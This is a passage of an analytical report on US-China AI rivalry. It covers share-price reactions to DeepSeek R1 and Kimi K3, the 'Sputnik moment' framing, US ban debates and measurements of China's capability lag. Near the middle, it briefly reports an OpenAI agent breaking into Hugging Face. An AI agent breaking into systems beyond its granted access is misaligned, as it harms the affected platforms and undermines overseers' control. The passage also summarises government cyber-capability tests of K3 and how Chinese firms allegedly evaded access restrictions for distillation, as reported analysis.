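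| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount in both windows, but Nvidia's two losses are less alike than they first appear. The January window covers one trading day and the July window covers two. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, the market's fall would account for 3 percentage points of Nvidia's loss each time, leaving 14 points in January and 1.6 in July. This correction is rough because Nvidia is itself a large part of the index.

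Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, suffered most in July. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Taboga argues that R1 was news about the cost of producing AI, whereas K3 was news that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at the going price. Such news is worst for companies whose main product is a similar model. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they can sell them to hundreds of millions of customers through their cloud services and apps, and their shares barely moved. The large American companies have similar protection. Moonshot itself needed more than a good model to run its business, and soon had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

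Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). It linked the losses at Zhipu and MiniMax to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese company could stay ahead of the others. On this view, the July sell-off was largely a response to competition within China.

### Other news in both windows

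Taboga does not claim to have measured the effect of either model. The figures are raw price changes, and companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have exaggerated a model's effect or hidden part of it, so the effect could be smaller or larger than the fall in prices.

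The chip sell-off was well under way before K3. Financial News (2026) reported that by July 21 the chip index was more than 20 percent below its recent peak. The index had lost only 5.8 percent in the K3 window. New American models had also come out, and in the eight days before Artificial Analysis reviewed K3, they had cut the cost of near-frontier performance by half or more.

The timing is also a problem. The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026), a Bloomberg report, dates K3's release to Friday, July 17, and says Zhipu fell 28 percent that day and the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.5 percent. Compared with Taboga's two-day figures, these imply that Zhipu had already lost about 10 percent on Thursday and that about half of the Nasdaq's two-day fall also came that day. If Bloomberg has the day right, K3 can't explain Thursday's losses unless word had leaked.

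Zhipu's shares were also unusually vulnerable to a fall. They had risen more than 1,100 percent by mid-July, and at times the company was valued at over $127 billion on the previous year's revenue of $106 million (Fortune, 2026). Such a high valuation depends almost entirely on investors' hopes for the future. On July 8, early investors became free to sell 25.68 million shares. Until then, only about 11.74 million had been freely tradable (FT Chinese, *From scarcity to execution*, 2026). MiniMax's early investors became free to sell a day later.

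The comparison between the two years is also incomplete, because Taboga has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, which had yet to list their shares. R1 might have hurt them as badly as K3 did. Among companies with prices for both periods, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all did worse in July 2026 than in January 2025. Investors may have thought the American lead was shrinking, and Howard Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, describes fears in Silicon Valley that it had narrowed to weeks. A bad week for technology shares could also explain the difference. Taboga's explanation accounts for Zhipu's fall better than for Meta's.

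### What share prices can say about a race

A share price reflects expected profits, which are a poor guide to which country is ahead. Nvidia can lose value because AI needs fewer chips, even if the American lead hasn't changed. It can also gain value from a race, because governments and companies in a hurry buy more chips. If investors had mainly concluded in January 2025 that the two countries would race harder, Nvidia's shares should have risen.

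Some investors expected a response from Washington. Raymond James predicted more federal spending on AI research and infrastructure, and the investment firm Evercore ISI predicted more spending on military AI, Confino reports. Share prices therefore reflected both the news about DeepSeek and guesses about the government's response, which could have opposite effects. For example, if R1 alone would have cut Nvidia's value by 20 percent and hopes of government spending restored 3 points, the net fall would be 17 percent, the same as from a smaller shock with no expected response.

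Share prices are even weaker evidence of the governments' intent. In the assurance game, a government needs to know how likely its rival is to hold back, and investors can't bet on that probability by buying shares in any of the companies Taboga compares. Shares in weapons makers might come closer, but Taboga doesn't include any. Chinese companies can also take customers from American ones even if neither government wants a race.

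Share prices do record surprise well. The fall on January 27 shows that investors had not expected a model like R1 at that price, and it shows when enough of them noticed. The fall was also news in itself. Officials who could not judge a reasoning model could see that Nvidia had lost $589 billion in market value in a day. They could easily take this as proof that China had caught up, although many of the investors who sold were worried that AI would need fewer chips.

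## How Washington and Beijing interpreted the "Sputnik moment"

Americans who took Nvidia's fall as proof that China had caught up called it a "Sputnik moment." On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It was about the size of a beach ball and did little except send out a radio signal. The rocket that carried it was more worrying, because it was a version of an intercontinental missile that the Soviets had flown successfully that August. A country that could put a satellite over the United States could probably land a warhead there too.

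### Sputnik and the missile gap

President Eisenhower told reporters five days later that the satellite had not raised his apprehensions "one iota." Much of Congress and the press disagreed, especially after a second Sputnik carried a dog into orbit in November and the first American attempt blew up on the launch pad in December. The United States put its own satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958, less than four months after the first Sputnik, but the political response continued. Eisenhower himself argued in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and national security, according to *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Also in 1958, the government created NASA and the Pentagon research agency now known as DARPA, and Congress put about $1 billion into education,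 with an emphasis on science, mathematics and foreign languages.

The Soviets had reached orbit first, but the "missile gap" that Americans inferred from this did not exist. A secret intelligence estimate of December 1957 projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Weeks after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap. By September 1961, satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway.

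American analysts correctly assessed the best Soviet rocket but misjudged how many the Soviets would build. In AI, too, one excellent model is little evidence of how many chips its developer has, or of how many such models the country could train and run.

### Who used the label, and for what

The investor Marc Andreessen made the comparison famous. On January 26, 2025, the day before Nvidia's fall, he posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Two days earlier he had called R1 a "profound gift to the world" because it was open. Washington had not welcomed Sputnik that way. The post recommended no policy, but Andreessen had been lobbying against AI regulation since at least 2023.

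Hetzner also quotes a post by Neal Khosla, a health technology founder, who called DeepSeek a "state psyop" that faked low costs to make American AI unprofitable. Khosla gave no evidence, but his post illustrates how quickly people turn news about how fast a rival is advancing into a claim about its intent.

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Donald Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industries to focus on competing to win. He also welcomed the cheaper method because it could save American companies money too. Trump didn't mention Sputnik, and he called for effort from companies rather than a new federal program. He had announced Stargate and signed an order to clear away his predecessor's AI rules the week before, prior to the panic over DeepSeek.

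Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate within days that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment," and used it to argue for wider bipartisan work on AI. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes the speech as a warning that the country risked losing its lead. Schumer and three other senators had already proposed in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research.

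OpenAI had the longest list of requests. Its March 2025 advice to the White House on the planned AI strategy, signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing." The company wanted relief from state AI laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted work, help building data centers and more government use of AI. It also compared DeepSeek to Huawei and suggested that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese models that put users' privacy or security at risk.

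Someone already wanted almost all of these measures before January. Andreessen wanted less regulation, Schumer wanted public research money, Trump wanted American companies to build faster, and OpenAI wanted help with its costs and legal risks. R1 may have changed their views of China's pace, but it did little to change the policies they wanted. The proposed ban on Chinese models is the most likely exception, since there is no need to ban a foreign product until people want it.

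### How well the comparison fits

The Soviet Union did something no country had done before when it launched Sputnik, while R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, nearly the same interval as between Sputnik and Explorer 1, the American response. On timing alone, R1 looks more like Explorer 1 than like Sputnik.

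Secrecy is another difference. The Soviet Union kept even the name of its chief rocket designer hidden until his death, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its methods. RUSI points out that Western companies had already experimented with many of these techniques. They could now copy DeepSeek's improvements and apply them with far more computing power. The published improvements are therefore a poor basis for a lasting lead, although free models can still take customers from companies that charge for theirs.

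The commentary also disputes the claim that R1 proved the export controls a failure. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800s, which it bought before the October 2023 revision banned them, so the controls may not have had time to work. This is a fair point, but supporters of the controls could repeat it after every good Chinese model unless they set a date by which the effects should show.

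Sputnik was a state project, so it was evidence of the Soviet state's aims. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so its success was much weaker evidence of Beijing's plans, though it was good evidence of what Chinese engineers could do.

Fareed Zakaria, the columnist and broadcaster, makes the best argument for the label in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*. He argues that the episode was in some ways "a much bigger deal than Sputnik" because a private company was behind it. Sputnik came from one favored state program, and few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more technologically advanced than America's. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, had done well at low cost in what Zakaria considers the most important technology of the future, despite years of American efforts to prevent this. China may have many more companies that can do the same. Zakaria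 admits that it was unclear how much the model had cost, how far DeepSeek had relied on American models and whether the government had quietly helped. If DeepSeek relied heavily on either American models or government help, his argument is much weaker.

Zakaria is also right about the surprise. Americans had assumed that their money, chips and talent would keep them well ahead, and R1 made that assumption look like hubris. A rival can cause an expectation shock without being the first to do something, as long as the other side did not think it could. "Sputnik moment" accurately describes how Americans felt in January 2025, but it is misleading about what DeepSeek had achieved.

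RUSI reserves the term "Sputnik moment" for events in which China surpasses American capabilities. One possibility is that Chinese companies put cheap models to better use across the economy, and American policymakers slowly realize that they backed the wrong approach. That might well matter more than any single model, but it would unfold over years rather than in a moment. The other is a breakthrough by a different route, such as the brain-inspired AI that some Chinese scientists are pursuing with government support. Either would be a more serious loss for the United States than Sputnik, which put it behind in satellites for four months. Its supposed lag in missiles was mostly imaginary.

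### Victory as seen from China

Chinese state media treated R1 as a triumph. In February 2025 the state news agency Xinhua described the model with the idiom *héng kōng chū shì*, meaning an arrival out of nowhere, and said China now led and the United States followed. A March article on its website said Washington had tried to strangle China's industrial development, and that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. In this view, sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate for themselves.

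One Chinese commentator called the release of R1 a "Pearl Harbor attack" on the AI world, according to *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (2025) from ACRI, an Australian institute that studies relations with China. ThePrint, an Indian news site, found a similar mood across Chinese online discussions, where many people thought R1 cast doubt on American dominance in technology. Some of this was certainly sincere. But Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, found that state media, accounts linked to the state and other pro-China accounts had spread the claim that R1 threatened American dominance. The online enthusiasm therefore may not reflect what ordinary Chinese people believed.

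Provincial leaders also used DeepSeek's success to promote their own goals. Huang Kunming, the party secretary of Guangdong, praised the company for "shaking up the American AI giants," as translated by MEMRI, a group that monitors foreign media. A Chinese-language article interpreted his remarks as a sign that the government saw DeepSeek as a direct challenger to the leading American AI platforms. Huang then said he wanted Guangdong to move out of low-end and mid-range industries and take the lead "among the many fierce competitors." DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, the capital of another rich coastal province, and officials in Guangdong may have been embarrassed that it wasn't in theirs.

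Beijing had noticed DeepSeek early. On January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report. On February 17 Liang was in the audience when Xi Jinping met the heads of China's leading private companies. Xi told them that their difficulties were temporary and promised fairer treatment. Six executives spoke, including the founders of Huawei and the electric carmaker BYD, but Liang did not.

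Xi's meeting was mainly meant to restore business confidence after the crackdown that had begun in 2020, not to mobilize for AI. Most of the speakers came from other industries, such as cars, animal feed and robots. Liang's invitation shows that Xi wanted DeepSeek's success associated with that effort, but not that he had decided to race for AGI.

Chinese observers also disagreed about what to learn from the success. According to the ACRI commentary, it would signal to Beijing that excessive control kills innovation. Singer and Sheehan's account suggests the opposite. They describe Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles that depend partly on how capable China considers itself. When China feels behind, as it did after ChatGPT, it loosens its rules. A more confident government could tighten them again, unless a weak economy held it back.

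A third interpretation was ideological. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, discusses an essay that presents DeepSeek as proof that socialism can produce AI for everyone. American AI, in the essay's account, follows the "profit-driven impulses of capital." The essay closes by citing OpenAI's lobbying of March 2025, so at least some Chinese readers saw Lehane's request for a ban as evidence of what American companies were like.

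### Liang Wenfeng on chips and AGI

Liang had been much less triumphant. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, six months before R1, he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. They therefore needed four times the computing power for the same result, although China had less of it available.

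By January 2025 DeepSeek had evidently closed much of that gap in efficiency, which supports Xinhua's claim that scarcity forces innovation, but this did not increase the supply of chips. A company that doubles its efficiency also gets more out of every additional chip, so it has more reason to want them. Liang's complaint and Xinhua's claim of victory are hard to reconcile unless the "blockade" was failing to prevent gains in efficiency while still limiting the supply of chips.

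Liang said DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and that people would see it in their lifetimes, whether it took two, five or ten years. He cared less about whether China was one year behind or two than about the difference between original work and imitation, and he thought China should start contributing to the technology instead of always following. He also defended publishing DeepSeek's models, arguing that secrecy gave companies only a temporary advantage.

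Liang was describing a company's ambition, although American readers could find evidence for a race in what he said. RUSI considers DeepSeek's focus on AGI the exception in China, where most AI companies were competing to cut costs and sell products. People at DeepSeek also did not necessarily see the United States as their opponent. Zhang reports that Liu Shengyu, the researcher whose September 2026 blog post described a "cruel arms race," wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

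### One chip, four meanings

Liu and Widder studied these differences systematically. They compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release, using US government documents, articles on Xinhua's website, discussions on Reddit and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked for three themes, each of which ties a physical object to a political story. For sovereignty the object is the chip, for scale it is the data center, and for openness it is the file that holds a model's weights. Their summary of what the chip meant to each group looks like this:

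| | Official texts | Public discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks (government) | Nvidia's share price (Reddit) |
| China | A blockade that failed (Xinhua) | Continued dependence on CUDA (Zhihu) |

Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Moving away from CUDA is slow and expensive. On Reddit, people mostly connected the chips with the $600 billion Nvidia had lost.

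In a report, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting" the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. After a Chinese laboratory did well with the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, officials in Washington concluded that the controls should be stricter, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, concluded that they were useless.

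Neither account fits the chip's history. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so for this chip the weakness was in the export rule, and the word "leak" wrongly suggests smuggling. DeepSeek also did not break a blockade by using chips that were legally on sale. The engineers on Zhihu had the most accurate view, since they could admire the model without supposing that China no longer needed Nvidia.

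Before R1, investors, power companies and the officials who designed export controls had all assumed that more capable AI would need ever more computing power. R1 needed far less than people had assumed its American competitors used. Yet neither government gave up on expanding computing power, according to Liu and Widder, and American officials cited China's efficiency as another reason to produce more energy and build faster. Xinhua said that Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from open-source software to contributing to it.

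Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create one, a process they call "discursive-material articulation." Governments use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real. This describes the official accounts of the chip well. If DeepSeek had done badly, Washington could have said that the controls worked and should continue, and Beijing could have said that China needed more self-reliance. If a government would have reached the same conclusion either way, DeepSeek's performance was not what persuaded it.

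A comparison of texts is limited evidence for that larger claim. It can show that officials justified data centers by pointing to DeepSeek, but not that they would have built fewer without it. Part of the contrast between Washington and Beijing may also come from comparing a congressional report, which exists to find problems, with a state news agency, which exists largely to celebrate successes. People who post about AI on Reddit and Zhihu are hardly typical citizens, though Liu and Widder's conclusion is mainly about technology enthusiasts, many of whom they found to be skeptical of the race.

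### The alarm over Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, alarmed David Sacks, an investor who had recently given up the title of Trump's AI czar but still advised the White House. China had been producing strong open-weight models for 18 months by then, so if people get used to such news, K3 should have caused less alarm than R1. "This is concerning," Sacks wrote the next day, noting that a Chinese model had for the first time come top in Frontend Code Arena, a test of how well models build web pages. He blamed bans on new data centers and proposals for federal approval of new models, adding, "This is how you lose the AI race."

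Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that Sacks had been recommending the same approach for years. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. K3 gave Sacks a counterargument, since no American approval process could stop a Chinese release. Others also tied K3 to their own causes. Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy and the AI researcher Gary Marcus wanted a congressional investigation.

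Sacks expressed alarm while it served as an argument against regulation, but he changed his tone when the debate turned to banning Chinese models. Within two days he was accusing the "leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He soon wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop," according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, took a harder line on July 22, accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale distillation and of using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that stole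 technology in this way. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who had promoted the Manhattan Project for AGI as a USCC commissioner, made similar accusations.

These accusations shifted attention from China's pace to its intent. If Moonshot had built K3 with American chips and the outputs of American models, K3 was evidence that China cheats, and much weaker evidence that China had caught up. American officials could believe that more comfortably than Andreessen's version of January 2025. Kratsios also said that ordinary distillation was legitimate and useful. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

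### Old plans for a ban

Officials had most of the tools ready, because they had considered them after R1. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a license.
- Security agencies could publish a warning that discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
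- An executive order could allow companies to host such models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Axios reports that officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four efforts. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* gives a different reason for the failure of the first. Citing Reuters, it says an interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid tension with Beijing. Both reasons could be true. By July 2026, some of the opponents had left the White House and talk of a ban had returned.

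According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, supporters of a ban mainly argued that Moonshot and others had built their models on stolen technology, and that open-weight models posed a safety risk because developers cannot withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had stressed this risk. Early evidence on safety was mildly reassuring, as American and British government testers reported on July 23 that K3's cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

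A ban would also have done little about such risks, because anyone outside the United States could still have downloaded the models. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) makes this objection and notes that when an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, in its defense. The title also shows that the comparison had become loose enough for a "Sputnik moment" to mean good news for open models anywhere, with no reference to a country falling behind.

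The most effective opposition came from American business. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on July 21 that the United States should not ban Chinese open models, and three days later he used his first post on X to defend open models. An association of 179 start-ups told the administration that losing access to foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence." The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, says that Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, would use a ban to lock in their position. It adds that the two AI companies had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, though OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both had a role and later signed an open letter against regulating open ones.

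Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. Both sides had clear commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Google sell access to Chinese models through their cloud services, and start-ups save money by using those models. Few American companies depended on a Chinese model in January 2025, but by July 2026 enough did that a ban would have immediately hurt American businesses.

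### What Washington decided

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had talked with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers. After the outcry, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models before release, which explicitly placed no restrictions on open models already released. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described policy on Chinese models as "far from resolved." Industry officials expected nothing drastic before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

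Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government still had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation. But on October 19 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. The order does not name Moonshot. It is dated July 24, in the middle of the alarm over K3, but the government kept it from the public for almost three months, including during Xi's visit.

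Beijing objected to the order as it had to the chip controls in 2022. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again accused Washington of "overstretching" national security, and the commerce ministry said that the order ignored the consensus between the two presidents, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang Weilan, 2026). Chinese state media also responded to a ban that Washington discussed but never imposed. A day after Axios revealed the discussions, the state-run Global Times published *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who saw them as a sign that the US feared losing a technological monopoly.

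Repeated shocks don't seem to have made officials less alarmed. Senior officials responded to K3 within a week and discussed measures at least as severe as those of 2025. They had less reason to be surprised, though, and fewer of them talked as if the United States had been overtaken. Their worry had shifted toward theft and dependence, for which Huawei and ZTE were a better precedent than Sputnik. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models that begins by recalling those two companies. Small American carriers kept buying their cheap equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and calls the free release of Chinese models a deliberate strategy to make other countries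 dependent. Its first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative," resembles the American response to Sputnik in 1958. Most of the others are about finding out where Chinese models are already running, defending against them and punishing the companies that copy American ones.

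## Whether the beliefs matched the rival's real pace and aims

After R1, many Americans thought China had caught up, and after Kimi K3 many thought it had done so by copying. Several organizations now measure the gap between the two countries' models, so these beliefs can be compared with evidence. Aims are harder to establish because the speeches and budgets that might reveal them fit more than one explanation.

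### How far behind China has been

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model. In its figures from around the end of 2025, American companies had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of between four and 14 months.

The comparison of American and Chinese models nearest in time to ChatGPT's release is from May 2023, in Stanford's AI Index. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 300-point gap means voters should prefer the stronger model about 85 percent of the time. By March 2026 the gap was down to 39 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and a model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent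 company, at 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). At that gap, voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

Stanford also expresses the 39-point lead as 2.7 percent, which is misleading because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change the predicted votes, but it would cut the lead to 1.6 percent.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. It measured each model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model scored as high and the release of the model's weights. R1 was 130 days behind, counting from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI's scores roughly agree. They place R1 (139.3) between o1-mini (136.6), one of those first models, and the full o1 (142.7), which followed in December. The margins of error overlap,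 so R1's exact position is uncertain.

Other estimates cover the periods between the shocks. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, when GPT-4o was about seven months old. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

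| Date | Chinese model | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | SemiAnalysis | About 7 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Raschka | 130 days |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Epoch AI scores | About 7.5 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days |
| November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |
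| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days |

The December 2025 figure is measured from the April 2025 release of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had almost the same score. The last two rows are for the same model. Its lag grew by 29 days over a 29-day period because no better open-weight model replaced it.

### Why the measurements disagree

How far V4 Pro appeared to trail American models depended heavily on the tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 percent against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, and 32 against 71 on a set of hacking challenges.

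CAISI combines such results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a gap of this size means GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance.

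CAISI may have an interest in finding a large American lead, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. The same pattern also appears in *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers can prepare their models for them, deliberately or not.

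Kimi K3's hacking skills are another example. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of a target, whereas the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3 was still not harmless, since it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts.

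Estimates for open-weight models are also only a rough guide to China. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at four months for the first part of 2026, but this may overstate China's lag because it leaves out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American open-weight model that Raschka compared, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, so the United States as a whole is much further ahead than its open models.

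These comparisons also cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a chart of public models would have understated the American lead at that time. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and outsiders cannot measure the unreleased models of either country.

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in scores. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used three months later for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it has low confidence in the GPT-5 figure. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. Stanford's figures, as reported by crypto.news (2026), put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but they exclude state funding, which matters more in China. Extra computing power lets a country run more experiments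 and more copies of a model, so ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether the ratio of computing power might matter more than the difference between the best models.

### Which beliefs moved toward the evidence

ChatGPT's release corrected a belief, held by many in the Communist Party, that China was level with the United States in AI. A gap of more than 300 Arena points shows that China was behind. Wang Zhigang's remark that China might need some time to reach OpenAI's level was vague but sound. The export controls did not reveal as much about the quality of American models.

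In November 2024 the error was on the American side. The USCC's report cited the Alibaba chairman's estimate that Chinese companies were at least two years behind, but the longest lag Epoch reports is 14 months, and V3 came out a month later. Americans who believed the two-year figure needed to revise it sharply, and did so because of R1. Those who then concluded that the lead had vanished overcorrected, since R1 was still about four months behind.

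OpenAI was right in March 2025 that the US lead was "not wide" but wrong that it was "narrowing". The study of 17 benchmarks found that the gap between open and closed models had been smallest around R1's release, and by the end of 2025 Epoch's scores put DeepSeek further behind than R1 had been. People who extrapolated the January 2025 trend expected China to catch up within months, but it did not.

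The reaction to Kimi K3 went too far in the same way. Estimates that China was six to 12 months behind had reassured American officials, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and in June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said that China was "trailing substantially," as quoted in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). CAISI's result for V4 Pro supported that view. After K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute claimed in the title of a report that China had "caught up in frontier AI," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. It would have been reasonable to reduce the estimated lag from about eight months to about three, with a longer lag for hacking.

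Both surprises tended to make the American lead look smaller than it usually is, because a Chinese model makes news on the day it comes out, when the gap is smallest. The gap then widens as American companies release new models, but these are less surprising and few people revise their estimates back.

### What copying would mean for China's pace

On September 8, 2026, the US government accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer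 stations" to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). This answers only part of the accusation, because the agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful but object to the evasion and the breach of American companies' terms of use. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs, so there is little doubt that the practice occurs.

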